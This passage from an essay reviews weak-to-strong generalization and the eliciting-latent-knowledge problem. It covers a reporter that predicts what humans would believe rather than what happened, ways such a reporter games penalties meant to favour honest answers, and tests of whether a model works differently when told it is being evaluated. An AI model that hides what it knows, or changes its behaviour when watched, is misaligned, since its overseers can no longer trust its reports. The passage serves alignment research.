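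Experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that a model needs both the component skills and some practice in combining them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares two ways to train a one-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it directly on combined tasks gave 10% accuracy on the paper's zero-shot test, while teaching it the component skills first and then using reinforcement learning on combinations gave 37%.

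*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left eight of 24 elementary skills, and every combination that used them, out of reinforcement learning. Training on the remaining skills didn't restore the missing ones. Adding the eight skills back one at a time, outside any combination, didn't help much with longer chains. Adding back examples that combined them with other skills restored much of the lost performance.

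Recombination has limits. Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had practised with rotating containers and rotating balls separately could solve some problems where both rotated, but they kept failing on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

On the knowledge account, the weak labels have to identify the right combination of parts the student already knows. With 100 known parts used three at a time in a fixed order, there are a million combinations, so about 168 labels could be enough. The gain should shrink as the number of steps grows, because the student becomes less likely to carry out the combination correctly even after finding it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found a partial remedy: before reinforcement learning, they added a stage of ordinary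 next-word training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. With the same total compute, this improved results on hard problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

The bias account also allows a gain, since a rule for combining parts is usually simpler than a list of all the combinations, but the student should need far more examples. Abreu and colleagues' student models still got most new combinations of facts wrong after 80,000 worked examples.

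Under either account, the supervisor's errors could keep the student from outperforming it. A supervisor that can manage five steps but not 20 will make most of its mistakes on long problems, and students quickly learn patterns based on length. It might be better to collect labels only on problems short enough for the supervisor and hope that the student extends the method to longer ones. But training on easy chess puzzles did not improve performance on the hardest ones, so this approach needs to be tested on each task.

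### Tasks that are absent altogether

If pretraining and reinforcement learning have given the student no relevant knowledge, the knowledge account predicts no gain over the supervisor. The student has to learn the task from the weak labels alone, and with enough of them it will become a copy of its supervisor. Yao and colleagues take this position.

Awano and Suzuki's theorem shows how much the student would lose without relevant pretraining. In the earlier example, pretraining had narrowed the search from 10,000 dimensions to 100, and the supervisor could start with an error of up to about 0.1. Without that pretraining, the search covers all 10,000 dimensions. If the formulas still hold there, the supervisor must already have almost mastered the task, with an error of at most about 0.01, and the number of samples needed rises from about 1,000 to about a million.

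If the student's gain comes from inductive bias, some of it should persist on tasks that pretraining did not cover. Oliveira and Paquette prove that it does for students with random features and no pretraining, though the student's squared error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's squared error. This doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues, who chose a target too hard to learn from a random start.

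A target is simple only relative to a particular student, and small details of the student's design can determine whether the target suits it. A network with ReLU units can learn a quadratic target but not a purely cubic one. Oliveira and Paquette show that a network with tanh, another common activation function, can learn the cubic target but not the quadratic one. Adding a typical constant inside the activation function makes both targets learnable.

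A task can be simple for a network but far beyond people. A quadratic rule over 100 measurements has about 5,000 coefficients, which nobody could apply by intuition, but it is one of the first patterns a ReLU network learns. The bias account is therefore most promising for superhuman tasks that are hard for people only because they involve so many numbers. It is less promising for judging whether a plan is safe, because the right answer depends on many facts about people that a generic preference for simplicity doesn't supply. In either case, the student can't recover a part of the truth that its supervisor lacks completely.

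The table lists the predictions of each account on its own. The numbers of labels are rough and assume that the errors are scattered.

| Task | Account | Gain over the supervisor | Weak labels needed | With scrambled labels | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from outcomes | Knowledge | Large, if the student represents what the supervisor asks about | Tens to hundreds | Near chance, unless the prompt identifies the concept | A human-level answer replaces the student's own |
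| Learned from outcomes | Bias | Depends on the errors | Thousands | Chance | The student copies regular errors |
| Built from covered parts | Knowledge | Shrinks as the number of steps grows | Hundreds | Near chance on new combinations | Right parts, wrong combination |
| Built from covered parts | Bias | Some, if the combining rule is simple | Tens of thousands | Chance | The student memorises combinations |
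| Absent altogether | Knowledge | None | As many as for any untrained learner | Chance | The student copies its supervisor |
| Absent altogether | Bias | None to large, depending on how simple the truth is for the student | Thousands or more | Chance | The student learns a simpler rule that is wrong |

Scrambling the labels hardly separates the accounts on these tasks, because both usually predict something close to chance. Counting labels works better.

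### A student that knows and doesn't say

Both accounts assume that the main alternative to learning the true rule is learning a set of mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more serious alternative, in which the student learns to predict its supervisor.

In their example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions might lead to a theft that the camera doesn't show, for instance because a thief has put a fake picture in front of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain information about the theft. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can supply labels only for situations that people understand.

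Two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that corresponds to the diamond and reports it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that. They agree whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

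*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that the human simulator in this example works out its answers in roughly the way a person would. It does not need a motive to please people, contrary to a common misreading. The concern is that simulating a person may be easier to learn in training than extracting what the predictor has inferred.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the labels contain no errors, because any mistake favours the human simulator, which predicts the mistake. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. When 30% of labels are wrong, each wrong label multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by $0.7/0.3$, or about 2.3. When only 1% are wrong, wrong labels are rarer, but each one multiplies the odds by 99.

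| Cost of the human simulator | Truth is the most probable rule if 30% of labels are wrong | Truth is the most probable rule if 1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | From about 84 to 245 labels | From about 11 to 1,360 labels |
| 30 bits | Never | From about 11 to 300 labels |
| 10 bits | Never | Tied with the simulator until the first wrong label |

With too few labels, the student can't identify the true rule, and with too many, it switches to predicting its supervisor. The range between the two is wider when the labels are better or the supervisor is harder to simulate. If the supervisor is easy to simulate, there may be no number of labels that works. Developers could give each additional label less weight, so that the total influence of the weak labels stays within the range.

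### Which reporter is simpler

A preference for simplicity might favour the direct translator, which only needs to locate each concept in the predictor. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, including how their concepts relate.

Christiano and colleagues accept this for a small predictor but not for a very large one. The complexity of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people are, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator, however, may become more complicated without any obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, counting the people is fairly easy. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs a longer and longer procedure to find them. At some point, imitating a human observer becomes simpler than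 translating.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't very realistic, and they don't claim that large models actually think in terms of atoms. They are looking for any plausible situation in which a training method fails. Still, the example is a problem for the bias account in particular. A strong preference for simple functions might lead a student to correct its supervisor's scattered errors, but also to settle on the human simulator. Early stopping and penalties on large weights wouldn't help, since Christiano and colleagues expect the example to defeat nearly all methods of that kind.

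### The cost of emulating a supervisor

A good counterargument is that imitation takes a lot of computation. Software that emulates an old games console usually needs a much more powerful computer than the console itself. Similarly, a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question. The translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, and this advantage might grow as models get larger. Developers could exploit it by penalising reporters that compute too much.

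Christiano and colleagues take this penalty more seriously than a plain preference for simplicity. They object that the training questions may not be hard enough. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but both reporters may be equally unable to make them. The penalty works only if the training set contains questions where reusing the predictor's work saves a lot of effort. They couldn't rule out that someone might construct such a set.

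A bad reporter can also find shortcuts. Suppose the penalty counts how much of the predictor's computation the reporter has to read before it answers. If a thief disables the camera early on, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe long before it can predict whether the thief will take it. A reporter that only predicts what people will believe can therefore read less than an honest one and receive a smaller penalty.

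The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a different proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the camera footage. If the simulator starts out much simpler and faster than the translator, it will still be simpler and faster with this trick added.

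The experiments with language models give some support to the idea that supervisors' errors are hard for students to imitate. Larger students in the GPT-4 family repeated fewer of these errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for future models. Their students had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They call this difference imitation saliency and think it may be inflating current results. When they made imitation trivial by writing the weak label into each question, little of the gain remained.

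Pretraining on human text may already have taught the model most of what it needs for emulation. A model that has read millions of reviews, exam answers and arguments doesn't need to reconstruct a person's reasoning from scratch to predict their verdict. It may have a feature for that verdict, just as it may have one for the truth. In the last table's terms, both rules might then take about 10 bits to specify, and the first wrong label would determine which one the student learns.

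Superhuman tasks could make the imbalance worse, because the pretraining data contains many human judgements on related questions but few correct superhuman answers. Pretraining would therefore prepare the student to simulate human judgements on these tasks better than to answer them correctly.

One could test this by including a large amount of the supervisor model's output in a student's pretraining data, then running the usual experiment. If imitation saliency matters, that student should recover less of the performance gap than one pretrained on the same amount of other text. Increasing the amount of supervisor output gradually would show how much is needed to remove the student's gain over the supervisor.

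### What people working on the problem expect

Burns and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because they think developers only have to extract what a strong model has already learned. They also suggest signs of success that require no true labels: the right generalization should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, be natural for the model, and stay consistent across related questions. A human simulator might also be natural for the model and mostly consistent, so disagreement with a mistaken supervisor is the most important sign, but it is the hardest to check without knowing the truth.

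In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some training method could get a model to report what it knows even in the worst case. Several of his team's ideas had made the simplest versions of the problem look solvable, and they weren't sure that any fundamental difficulty remained. According to Patel's summary in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano is now more worried. He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The later estimate covers every approach to control, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

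In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman systems is more or less beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes avoiding weak labels where possible by training an assistant to predict the results of experiments on another model, each written as a computer program. For example, one program gives a model the same tasks with and without a notice that it is being evaluated, and measures whether the quality of its work changes. Running the program produces the label, so the training data can't be wrong about what the program outputs.

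These labels can still be wrong about what people wanted to know. In Steinhardt's example, another language model rates the quality of the work, so the label is correct about the rating but may be wrong about the quality. Steinhardt also hypothesizes that such programs can express any well-defined question about a model. This has not been established, and many questions about superhuman work concern the outside world rather than a model.

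Even so, labels of this kind address the weakness that Christiano and colleagues identified. The human simulator survives training because people supply the answers, so it can match them by predicting what people would say. People can't predict the results of most of these experiments, so an assistant that simulated a person would get many of them wrong. Training should therefore push the assistant to rely on what it can work out for itself. It isn't yet known whether an assistant trained this way would also answer honestly on questions that no program can settle.
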